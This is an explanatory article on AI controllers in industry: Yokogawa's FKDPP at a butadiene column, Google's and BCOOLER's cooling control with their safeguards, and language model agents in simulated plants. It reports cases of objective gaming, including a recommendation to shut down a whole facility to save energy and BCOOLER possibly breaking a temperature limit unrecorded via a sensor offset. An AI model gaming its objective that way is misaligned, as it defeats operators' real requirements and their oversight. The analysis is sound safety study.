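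Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested KDPP on a training rig with three water tanks. Water runs from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one. The agent controlled a valve at the top and had to hold the bottom tank at 30% full, so each action took time to have an effect. Every two seconds it could leave the valve alone or move it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. With the bottom tank's level L in per cent, the reward was

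R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

The agent earned three points when the tank level was at the target, two when it was 10 percentage points away, and none when the tank was empty. It had 30 trials of 200 steps each, which took about four hours in all. The researchers repeated the whole learning process ten times with each of two setups. The agent read the instruments once per step in one setup and four times per step in the other.

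| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| KDPP, four readings per step | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |
| KDPP, one reading per step | Did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |

The successful agent settled in less than half the time the PID controller took, but the PID controller ended closer to the target. The researchers tuned the PID controller with a method from 1942 that often makes the level overshoot, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference in settling time.

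The failed setup had the same algorithm, reward and tanks, but its agent received only one reading per step. Four readings in two seconds show which way the water is moving and how fast, which probably explains the difference. The single readings were accurate, but the agent still chose badly because they left out information it needed.

The rig had only one valve. With five possible moves for each valve, two valves allow 25 combinations and ten allow almost ten million (5¹⁰). The "factorial" part of FKDPP splits the choice of moves into smaller choices so that the agent need not explore every combination. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) reports that a close relative of FKDPP learned a stable policy for a whole simulated chemical plant.

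Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), an interview with Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan, also says FKDPP needs 30 trials. That number excludes the work of finding settings with which the algorithm learns well. Yokogawa's researchers considered this work enough of a burden to design a variant that keeps improving even with poor settings (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022, *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*).

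### From the simulator to the live column

Each trial on the rig began with an empty bottom tank. Operators can't drain a working distillation column 30 times to train a controller, so JSR and Yokogawa trained the agent on a simulator. The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022, and the agent gained control in stages.

| Stage | What a wrong choice could do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
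| Training on the simulator | Nothing to the plant, but a flaw in the simulator could teach the agent a bad habit | Review by engineers |
| Review against past operating data | Nothing to the plant, unless reviewers missed it and it came up again later | Engineers could send the model back for more training |
| Operators type in the AI's valve settings | Disturb the real column, if an operator accepts it | The operator, then the plant's usual safeguards |
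| The AI moves the valves | Disturb the real column without anyone's approval | Limits on the AI's commands, operators, interlocks and safety systems |

Past data can only partly test a new controller, because the records show how the column responded to the operators' valve moves, not the AI's. If the AI would have opened a valve further, engineers can judge whether that looks sensible, but the records don't show what the level would have done next. The engineers also examined what the AI would have done during past problems, which tests it on the kinds of trouble the plant had already had. Sakura said the team sent the model back for training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

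For six months, operators typed in the settings themselves. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, round the clock, that would be about 17,500 recommendations, each of which an experienced operator could refuse. The companies' statements do not include the share that operators refused. That share would be the best available estimate of how often the AI chose wrongly on the real column, although operators may also have refused some good recommendations.

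Once the AI moved the valves itself, a wrong choice could let the liquid level drift, make the butadiene impure or waste steam. A large, prolonged error could flood the bottom of the column or leave a pump without liquid, and butadiene is a flammable gas.

Engineers can design the reward to discourage wrong actions. Gopalakrishnan says FKDPP learns to stay within boundaries because it receives a penalty as it moves away from the desired result. But a penalty does not rule out a bad action, and *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control (2025)* describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits also restricted the AI, and according to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

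How much protection those limits provide depends on their values, which the companies' statements do not give. On the water rig, no single command could move the valve by more than 3 percentage points. If a controller with that cap acted every 15 minutes, it would need two and a half hours to take a valve from 50% to 80%, so operators would have time to notice a mistake. If it acted every two seconds, as on the rig, it would need only 20 seconds. A limit on the valve's total range would give the same protection at either speed.

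The column's interlocks and safety instrumentation stayed in place, but wasted steam would not normally trigger them.

Operators could also stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system, which for these two valves meant adjusting them by hand every 15 minutes. This is a good fallback as long as the operators remember how to do it. When ENEOS Materials adopted the AI, Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology there, named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems. After several years of automatic control, the plant may have fewer people who can take over the column in bad weather, unless it has its operators practise.

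### The 35-day run and the phone calls

The AI controlled the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The butadiene met the plant's standards and JSR shipped it. Yokogawa wrote that "basically, no human intervention was required", and Sakura later said that nobody took over manually.

One member of the production team recalled several calls from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now say they can learn from these moves.

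During the run, however, the operators could not easily tell a clever move from a wrong one until the level responded. The set of acceptable actions, A(x), can contain many actions, and an experienced operator may have used only a few of them. The calls also suggest that some operators did not feel free to stop the AI on their own. Agreeing in advance on a level at which they should stop it without asking would save time in an emergency. The plant could base that rule on the model's current working range, which is within 5% of the target level. Staff hope to narrow that range to about 2%.

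### A year of operation and 40% less steam

After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for almost a year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that operation stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year, and that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control.

The 40% saving applies only to the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam. It is measured against people adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. The statement gives no tonnages and mentions no correction for weather or production rate. The saving could well be real and large, since staff say the AI can operate both valves at once and a person cannot, but another plant could not predict its own saving from the published figure alone.

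It also does not show how much of the saving required the AI to act without approval. At Evonik, Chemical Processing reported a 6% steam saving from an AI that only gave advice, but the two percentages measure different things. The six months in which operators typed in the AI's settings would make a better comparison. If most of the saving appeared then, the owner could have kept human approval and still saved nearly as much steam.

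The companies' accounts differ on whether the AI model stayed the same. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa wrote that the same model could remain in use after modifications during the shutdown. In its later case study, the company wrote that a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if engineers found that the old model still worked and replaced it anyway. But if the new version ran for the rest of the year, that year's operation is weak evidence on whether a model can keep working after changes to the plant without retraining.

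### What a run without incident can show

Sakura said in September 2026 that the technology had operated for more than four years "without model-related problems". That is roughly 35,000 hours, minus shutdowns, and is good evidence that the controller can handle the column's ordinary conditions, including all four seasons and daily changes in the feed. The first 35 days alone were much weaker evidence, because they covered only winter weather and were too short, at 840 hours, to rule out a failure every few hundred hours.

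The hours also cover more than one controller. The version from April 2022 replaced the one that ran for the first 35 days, and staff later said they were building another. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations where the old version did well, so the old version's record is only partial evidence of how the new one will perform. The plant keeps the existing model as a fallback in case a new one fails, which limits the damage from a bad update if somebody notices it.

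The AI may also have made wrong choices that went unreported because a limit blocked the command or an operator corrected the result without calling it a model-related problem. To estimate how often the AI chooses wrongly, an engineer would need to know how many times the limits changed its commands, how many times operators stopped it, and how many hours the level spent outside its 5% band. The companies' statements do not give these figures.

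Some dangerous conditions, such as a level sensor giving a wrong reading, may not have occurred. Other measurements might reveal the error, but only if the model had learned to use them to detect it or someone had written a separate check.

### Deployments after Yokkaichi

In February 2023 Yokogawa began selling FKDPP for edge controllers, which are small industrial computers near the equipment. In its launch announcement, Yokogawa (2023) said the AI took about 10 minutes to settle, compared with 30 for an automatically tuned PID controller. Gopalakrishnan also describes a trial at a Japanese craft brewer that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240, and says a typical project takes one to two years.

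Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system* describes a similar system at another company, ENEOS Corporation, which developed it with the AI company Preferred Networks. The system has run a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery since January 2023 and uses 363 sensors for its predictions. The two companies report that it is more efficient than manual operation.

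The gas plant at Fadhili went further than Yokkaichi by running several FKDPP agents at once. When one agent changes a flow, the others have to respond, so an action that is acceptable by itself may be wrong in combination with theirs. According to Engineer Live, engineers introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time. This makes it easier to identify which agent caused a problem, but some problems can appear only when all the agents are running.

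In their statements, the companies mention no accident, withdrawal or off-spec batch in any of these deployments. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a customer that tried the AI and gave it up would have little reason to announce it. The clearest recorded failure is still the water-tank agent that never settled.

AI control became a standard feature of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main plant control system, on 19 November 2026, according to the company's announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, says the AI now runs as a block inside the controller that handles the ordinary loops, and operators monitor it as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Owners who upgrade will no longer need a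 separate integration project, but they will still need a simulator, a review by people who know the process, and a period in which operators can refuse the AI's choices, and they cannot rely on Yokkaichi's record if they skip those stages.

The new version also includes a learned estimator, which calculates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. This could give a controller information that no physical sensor supplies in real time. But if a plant uses the estimate for control, model drift will have the same effect as sensor drift, so the plant needs regular laboratory samples to check the estimate.

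## AI control of chillers and pumps in Google's cooling plants

At Yokkaichi, FKDPP learned a rule for moving the valves by practising in a simulator. Google's cooling controllers instead predict the result of each of many possible actions, discard those that look unsafe and choose the one that should use the least energy. A wrong prediction can therefore lead them to choose an unsafe or wasteful action.

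### From advice in 2016 to direct control in 2018

Google began applying machine learning to data centre cooling in about 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first system. One set of neural networks learned from past sensor records to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommendation would break an operating limit.

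Evans and Gao reported that AI control cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced PUE overhead (the energy used by everything except the computers) by 15%. They published a graph of one typical test day. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

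At that stage, managers decided whether to follow each recommendation (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). Operators said following the advice took too much effort, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without that effort. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI was directly controlling cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, chose its actions in the cloud and sent them to the site's control system, which checked them before carrying them out.

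Energy savings per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. These savings were measured against each site's performance before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment may have contributed. Google had restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the technology allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

Some of the AI's choices surprised the staff. It made colder water than usual in winter, and Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* reports that it sometimes suggested reducing water flow where engineers would have increased it.

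### What the controller measures and sets

The fullest public description is of a later version called BCOOLER. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested it in two chiller plants run with Trane, a supplier of building controls, and reported the results in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They say its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

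A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water. The chilled water absorbs heat from the building and returns to the chiller. A second loop of water, called condenser water, carries that heat to a cooling tower outdoors.

BCOOLER read 50 measurements every five minutes, including temperatures, flows and which machines were running. The team had selected these from 176. It then chose 12 values, which at one site had these ranges:

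| What BCOOLER chose | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature for each of three chillers | 40–52°F |
| Number of chillers in normal operation | 0–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling, when cold weather does the work | 0–3 |
| Chilled water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F |
| Number of cooling towers | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
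| Number of condenser water pumps | 1–3 |
| Number of chilled water pumps | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled water loop | 12.5–20 psi |

Most of these are setpoints for ordinary control loops.

### How it rejects actions

In symbols, the controller looks for a policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · r(t) ]

subject to a_min ≤ a(t) ≤ a_max

and c(s(t), …, s(t+T)) ≤ L

The reward r is minus the chiller plant's energy use in a five-minute step, so lower energy use gives a higher reward. The symbol a stands for the actions, s for the readings, and γ for the weight on later rewards. In practice, BCOOLER weighted the next 15 minutes equally and minimised average power over that period.

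The second line limits the actions themselves, for example by requiring a chiller's setpoint to stay below a certain temperature. BCOOLER could always satisfy these 59 limits because it chose the actions. The third line limits the sensor readings that follow. Here c might be the highest supply water temperature during the next 15 minutes and L the highest the building's managers allow. Nobody could guarantee that these 24 limits would be met, because the readings also depend on the weather and the people in the building.

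Each decision had four steps:

1. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the limits on actions. Most were small changes from the current settings.
2. Ten neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predicted the average power and the 24 limited readings for every combination.
3. The software rejected an action if μ + σ > L for any limited reading, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. The more the networks disagreed, the further a prediction had to be from the limit.
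4. In 95% of decisions BCOOLER chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted power plus σ, which favoured savings on which the networks agreed. In the other 5% it explored, choosing at random with a preference for actions that looked promising but uncertain.

BCOOLER made one decision every five minutes, so the 5% that were exploratory came to about 14 a day. These had to pass the same filter as the others, and they gave BCOOLER data on settings it had rarely tried. It retrained its networks every day.

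### When the worst action looks best

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the controller considers four actions. The "±" figures are the standard deviations of the ten predictions.

| Action | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | True power | True peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 500 ± 5 kW | 43.0 ± 0.3°F | 500 kW | 43.0°F |
| Raise the chiller setpoint by 1°F | 490 ± 5 kW | 44.0 ± 0.3°F | 490 kW | 44.0°F |
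| Raise the chiller setpoint by 2°F | 480 ± 5 kW | 45.0 ± 0.3°F | 480 kW | 45.0°F |
| Switch off a condenser pump | 460 ± 5 kW | 43.2 ± 0.3°F | 515 kW | 46.0°F |

The filter rejects the third action because 45.0 + 0.3 is above 45. Switching off the pump has the best score of the remaining actions, 460 + 5 = 465, so the controller chooses it.

The networks have correctly learned that the pump uses 40 kW, but not that the chiller needs 55 kW more when less water carries its heat away, or that the chiller can then no longer keep the supply water cold enough. The chosen action uses more power than any other and breaks the temperature limit.

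All ten networks learned from the same records, so if the plant has almost always run that pump, they can all make the same mistake, and the standard deviation does not reveal it. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem when their model at first failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected total energy use.

When a controller searches many possible actions for the one with the lowest predicted power use, it tends to choose one whose power use the model underestimates, even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose 100,000 actions would all use the same power, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 kW. The action that looks best will, on average, use about 22 kW more than predicted. In a real plant the effect is smaller but still present, because similar actions tend to have similar errors.

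The readings taken after a wrong action should show the mistake, and the next day's training can include them. In an office building, 15 minutes of excess warmth may be acceptable if the controller learns from it.

### Two trials of three months

One trial took place at a university plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other at a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In each three-month trial, control of the plant alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's ordinary controller, which follows rules written by engineers.

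Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after every handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers only within each group. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the ordinary controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial site, and it kept readings within the 24 limits about as often.

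This was a fairer comparison than Google's 2018 figures, and Trane's controller was harder to beat because Trane had tuned it beforehand. But the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved most in cooler weather and at lower loads. When the equipment ran close to full capacity, BCOOLER had fewer actions to choose from, so savings over a full year with a hot summer might be smaller.

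The saving also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes or autumn weather might explain this, but they could not separate the effects of the three.

### Difficulties with data, constraints and changing equipment

The team had no accurate simulator of the plants. They started with less than a year of records from the old controller and gained about 300 examples a day, but the facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks.

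The ordinary controller had kept many settings the same throughout the old records, so the first models trained on them ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the other readings. They scored well on past data but were no help in choosing between two actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a related weakness in data centre research, where studies rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

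Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers should use more power than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons. The team relied mainly on these tests to decide whether to deploy a new model, even when its general prediction error had increased. They also gave each part of the network only the inputs relevant to its prediction. To teach the model about the condenser pumps, they trained it only on data from BCOOLER's own decisions, although they had about ten times as much from the ordinary controller.

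Some sensor data were missing, stuck or physically impossible. Other readings jumped suddenly or were in different units from the limits. The software caught many of these problems, but people found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the plant had switched it off.

The constraints were hard to write down because facility managers could recognize unacceptable situations but had never needed to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others prevented it from doing things the ordinary controller did, and the team worked with Trane to relax them. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that were too tight, so a recorded violation was not always a wrong decision. In the terms used for the dry pump, the team was still working out A(x), the set of acceptable actions, while the controller was running.

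Actions also took effect over different periods. A change in water flow takes about five minutes, but BCOOLER could switch a chiller on or off only once every two hours, to avoid wearing it out. A 15-minute prediction could not show whether the remaining chillers would cope for two hours, so the team used a fixed rule to decide when to switch chillers on or off. They also kept the order in which the chillers start out of BCOOLER's control, because it can change only every few weeks.

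BCOOLER also had to choose settings within a minute, and even a coarse list of possible settings had about 10 million combinations. The software removed forbidden combinations as it built the list. Different settings matter in free cooling, so BCOOLER always produced values for both modes, and the plant ignored those it did not need.

The plants kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral scale build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Sensor readings drift, then jump back when someone recalibrates the sensors. Engineers also changed the software that carries out BCOOLER's commands several times during the trials. Because of these changes, the team could not test how much each of its fixes had helped.

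A sensor error shows how hard it can be to judge a learned choice. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, but one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the shared one. When that chiller was set to 45°F, the shared sensor read 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared reading to 45°F and saved energy.

Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the shared sensor was reading 2°F low, the water was really at 47°F, and BCOOLER had learned to break the limit without a violation being recorded. A third, recently calibrated thermometer could show which sensor was wrong.

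### Google's eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms in the 2018 system. The table shows the kind of wrong decision each one could catch.

| Safeguard | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which removes low-confidence actions | A choice based on conditions the networks hardly know |
| Two checks of each action, in the cloud and on site | A command outside the limits that operators have written |
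| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | A permitted command that turns out badly in the readings |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | The same bad command, before the AI can repeat it |
| Smooth transfer when the AI hands over | A sudden change caused by the handover itself |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A missing or outdated command, after a lost connection |
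| Ordinary rules as a backup | No wrong decision by itself, but it gives the plant another controller |
| Human override at any time | Anything an operator notices, even if it breaks no written limit |

The uncertainty filter would miss the pump example above because the networks' predictions agree. The on-site check would also miss it if switching off a pump is normally allowed. Monitoring would catch the rise to 46°F after it happened, if the supply sensor was accurate. If the action had wasted energy but kept the water cold, it might have continued until an operator or later training corrected it.

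BCOOLER had similar protection. The ordinary controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept BCOOLER's commands. The ordinary controller took over again automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or could not find any permitted action. The AI team and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. This fallback was easier to use than the one at Yokkaichi, where operators would have had to adjust valves themselves. Everyone knew that the ordinary controller worked because it ran the plant every other day during the trials.

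### Meeting the objective and missing the point

CIO Dive reports that when Google first used machine learning to make its data centres more efficient, the algorithms recommended that engineers "shut down the entire facility" to save energy. This would have fully met the objective, which did not include the engineers' requirement that the computers keep running.

A controller can improve a data centre's PUE while increasing its total power use, and smaller mismatches of this kind are easier to miss. Suppose the computers use 1,000 kW and everything else uses 100 kW, which gives a PUE of 1.10. The controller lets the air get warmer and saves 30 kW of cooling, but the fans inside the computers then speed up and use 40 kW more, which counts as computing energy. The PUE improves to 1,110 / 1,040 ≈ 1.07, although the site now uses 10 kW more.

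BCOOLER's objective covered only the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water can make fans elsewhere in a building work harder, and neither the objective nor the 9% and 13% savings would include the extra fan energy. The limit on water temperature reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A cautious operator may keep the water a few degrees colder than necessary, as protection against a bad sensor or a sudden crowd. This extra cooling uses energy, so a controller that minimises energy will tend to run as close to the temperature limit as its uncertainty allows. Engineers who want a margin have to include it in the limit.

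*LC-Opt* (2025) tested learned controllers in a simulation of liquid cooling for data centres. One controller cut cooling power for the computers by 13% compared with standard rules, but kept temperatures in the ideal range only 65% of the time, against 77% under the rules. A controller that also operated the valves saved 10% and stayed in the range as often as the rules did. The first controller's problem may therefore have been a lack of suitable actions more than a badly written objective.

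### AI cooling in 2025 and 2026

Google still uses AI to fine-tune the cooling of its data centres, according to Latitude Media's *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be another kind of predictive controller. The survey classes the BCOOLER trials as reinforcement learning, but describes them as two field experiments rather than a lasting, broad rollout.

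Jim Gao, who worked on Google's 2016 and 2018 systems, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control of liquid cooling for AI computers. When a large training job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra (2026) says an ordinary PID loop responds three to five minutes late because it reacts only after the coolant warms up. Its reinforcement learning agent monitors the electrical power going to the computers and changes the cooling setpoints in under ten seconds.

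In tests on an NVIDIA cluster and at the cloud company CoreWeave, the agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. CoreWeave is now extending it across its liquid-cooled data centres. The supplier reported these results, but they come from a direct comparison on live equipment.

Phaidra also proposes that owners use the steadier temperatures to run the coolant warmer and save energy. Warmer coolant would make a wrong decision more serious, because the chips could heat up less before they had to slow down. An owner who raises the temperature should check that the fallback controller can still handle a sudden load at the new setting.

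The data centre company Equinix is more cautious. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, says the company's reinforcement learning models make small changes to airflow, within limits that keep the recommendations safe. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre with a controller trained on past records.

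Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that data centres increasingly use AI for cooling, but warns that the reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another site would save. The industry's best-known figure is still the 40% saving Google reported in 2016.

Trust is another obstacle. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of the largest computing sites would be reluctant to rely on an optimiser they cannot inspect, and calls for explicit checks on whether its choices are safe and physically plausible. BCOOLER's engineering tests were an early version of such checks. A test requiring the model to predict more work for the chiller when a condenser pump stops would have exposed the error in the pump example before the controller operated the plant.

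## Language model agents running a simulated timber dryer

Engineers built the controllers at Yokkaichi and in Google's cooling plants for one job each. A language model agent starts from general knowledge and learns about a plant from whatever its tools return. In November 2026 the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reported that the research institute RISE had tested such agents on a simulated sawmill. In the simulation, a moisture sensor gradually went wrong, and none of the models found the fault.

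The agents' job was to monitor a timber dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. A sensor sent false but plausible readings that led to damaged timber in the simulation, but no alarm sounded. This fits the narrow definition of a decision integrity failure because nobody had attacked the sensor, and staying silent was the wrong action once the timber was at risk.

Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or give the number of runs, the agents' tools and limits, or any other faults that RISE tried. It also does not make clear whether the agents or an ordinary control loop ran the dryer on the false readings. The magazine says that Joakim Eriksson of RISE built the simulator, but not how closely it matches a real dryer or whether it is related to Torksim and Torksim LC, the timber-drying simulation tools that RISE offers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that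 this failure can happen, but almost no evidence of how often it would.

The work belongs to a project that has only just begun, so more detail may follow. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), a page from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds the project, lists a budget of 11.8 million kronor and an end date of April 2029. The plan includes work on AI close to the process and pilots in production.

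### How a five-point error gets past the alarms

Timber's moisture content is the weight of its water divided by the weight of the dry wood. Suppose a dryer holds a load with 20 tonnes of dry wood at 60% moisture, and the sawmill wants to stop at 15%. The dryer removes 5 percentage points a day, so the job should take nine days. (Real timber dries more slowly towards the end, but a constant rate keeps the arithmetic simple.)

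From the first day, the sensor reads too high, and its error grows by half a point a day. Its reading falls by 4.5 points a day instead of 5, so it reaches 15% on day ten. By then the wood is at 10%, and timber that dries too far can crack and warp.

A rate-of-change alarm will not catch this drift. An alarm might sound when the reading moves by more than 2 points in an hour, but the drift contributes only 0.02 points an hour, about a hundredth of that limit. It also makes the reading change slightly more slowly than it should. High and low alarms don't help either, because every value between 60% and 15% is normal at some stage of drying. The displaced sensors at Taum Sauk, by contrast, produced a sudden drop that someone could have noticed.

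An agent that looks only at recent readings has the same difficulty detecting the drift as the alarm does. Over an hour, the measured moisture falls by 0.19 points instead of 0.21, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. Detecting the drift requires comparing the reading with a quantity that does not depend on the sensor.

### Checking the sensor against weight, time and energy

Weight is the best check for this load. The load gets lighter as the wood loses water, and its total weight should equal the dry weight multiplied by one plus the moisture content.

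| Day | True moisture | Sensor reading | Weight implied by the reading | Weight on the scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 32.0 tonnes | 32.0 tonnes |
| 3 | 45% | 46.5% | 29.3 tonnes | 29.0 tonnes |
| 6 | 30% | 33% | 26.6 tonnes | 26.0 tonnes |
| 9 | 15% | 19.5% | 23.9 tonnes | 23.0 tonnes |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 23.0 tonnes | 22.0 tonnes |

The gap grows by 0.1 tonne a day. An alarm set at 0.3 tonnes would sound on day three, when the sensor was only 1.5 points out and the timber was still far too wet to be overdried. The comparison works because it measures the accumulated error, while a rate-of-change alarm measures only the latest increase.

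Calculating moisture from the load's weight requires a good estimate of its dry weight. If the sawmill had estimated 19.4 tonnes instead of 20, a 3% error, the final 22.0 tonnes on the scales would imply 13.4% moisture. That is close enough to the reading of 15% to hide most of the drift. Oven-drying a few sample boards before the load goes in would reduce this uncertainty.

Drying time is a weaker check. The load takes ten days instead of nine, but a cold week or a wetter batch might also add a day. NSC's *Predicting Moisture Content in Timber Drying*, a project description from Linköping University, describes Swedish drying schedules as conservative by design, with long cycles, so a sawmill may not notice one more day.

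Energy use has a similar weakness. Evaporating a tonne of water takes at least about 650 kilowatt-hours. The readings imply that 9 tonnes have evaporated, which would need 5,850 kilowatt-hours, while the 10 tonnes that actually evaporated needed 6,500. That 11% difference could be mistaken for heat lost through the dryer's vents and walls. Drying time and energy use are still worth comparing together, because the same fault should make both too high, load after load.

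### The boiling frog threshold

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) asked whether learned controllers fail to notice slow changes, as frogs in gradually heated water are wrongly said to do. The experiments used four simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning to walk or run. For each robot, a separate neural network predicted the next readings from the current readings and the robot's action. Large prediction errors were meant to reveal that something had gone wrong.

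After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the robot's speed readings for up to 700 more steps, testing 16 growth rates. The detectors almost never detected errors that grew more slowly than a certain threshold, but almost always detected those that grew slightly faster. Three kinds of detector showed this sharp transition, although the threshold depended on the detector and the robot. For one robot, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 per step as Hong changed the detector's settings.

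The same problem can affect a dryer. If the moisture sensor has drifted, a model that predicts the next reading from the current one can do so almost perfectly while both readings are five points too high. A model that estimates moisture from weight, or from heat and time, avoids this error because it does not use the sensor's readings.

Retraining can also hide sensor drift. A model retrained every day, as BCOOLER's was, may come to treat the drifted readings as normal. The owner can guard against this by keeping an older version, trained soon after the sensor was calibrated, and comparing the two.

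Making the predictor bigger did not help in Hong's tests. Larger networks made smaller errors, but the threshold stayed nearly the same because the main detector measured each error against the network's own normal variation. CUSUM, a well-known method that adds up small deviations, raised false alarms more than 95% of the time even without drift, because it assumes that the errors behave the same way throughout, and they did not.

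Hong also found that every detector missed errors that swung evenly above and below zero, however large. A one-legged hopping robot often fell before any detector had enough data. At one drift rate it fell after an average of 25 steps, while a detector needed about 50. But this robot fell in about half of its runs even with almost no drift. A dryer's operators have days to respond rather than a fraction of a second, so the sharp threshold is the more relevant finding for slow equipment. Hong tested only simulated robots and artificial drift, so the threshold values can't be applied to a moisture sensor.

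### Twenty faults in a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), from Imperial College London, gives a much fuller account of language model agents at work. It describes a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant had eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. An agent could change setpoints and the production rate, start standby pumps and operate some emergency equipment, but it could not override the interlocks.

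A statistical monitor watched the plant and called the agent when the readings no longer fitted together. Either a language model or a fixed lookup method then ranked possible faults. The agent received this ranking along with relevant facts about the equipment, and proposed up to three commands. In most set-ups, something then checked the proposal before the plant carried it out:

- a second call to the same language model, asked to review the plan;
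- a simulation of the next 30 minutes;
- fixed rules on whether the agent had the authority, the evidence and the right procedure for the action;
- the fixed rules followed by a simulation.

The agent could revise a rejected plan up to three times. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. With no agent and no human operator, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20. The table gives the number of shutdowns with each agent.

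| Model | No check | Second model call | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, deciding on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, deciding on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, deciding on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

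These are good results for small, cheap models. The agents prevented at least three of the 18 shutdowns in every set-up, and ten or more in most. The 100 runs in which GPT-5 nano decided on new events cost $1.58 in total fees.

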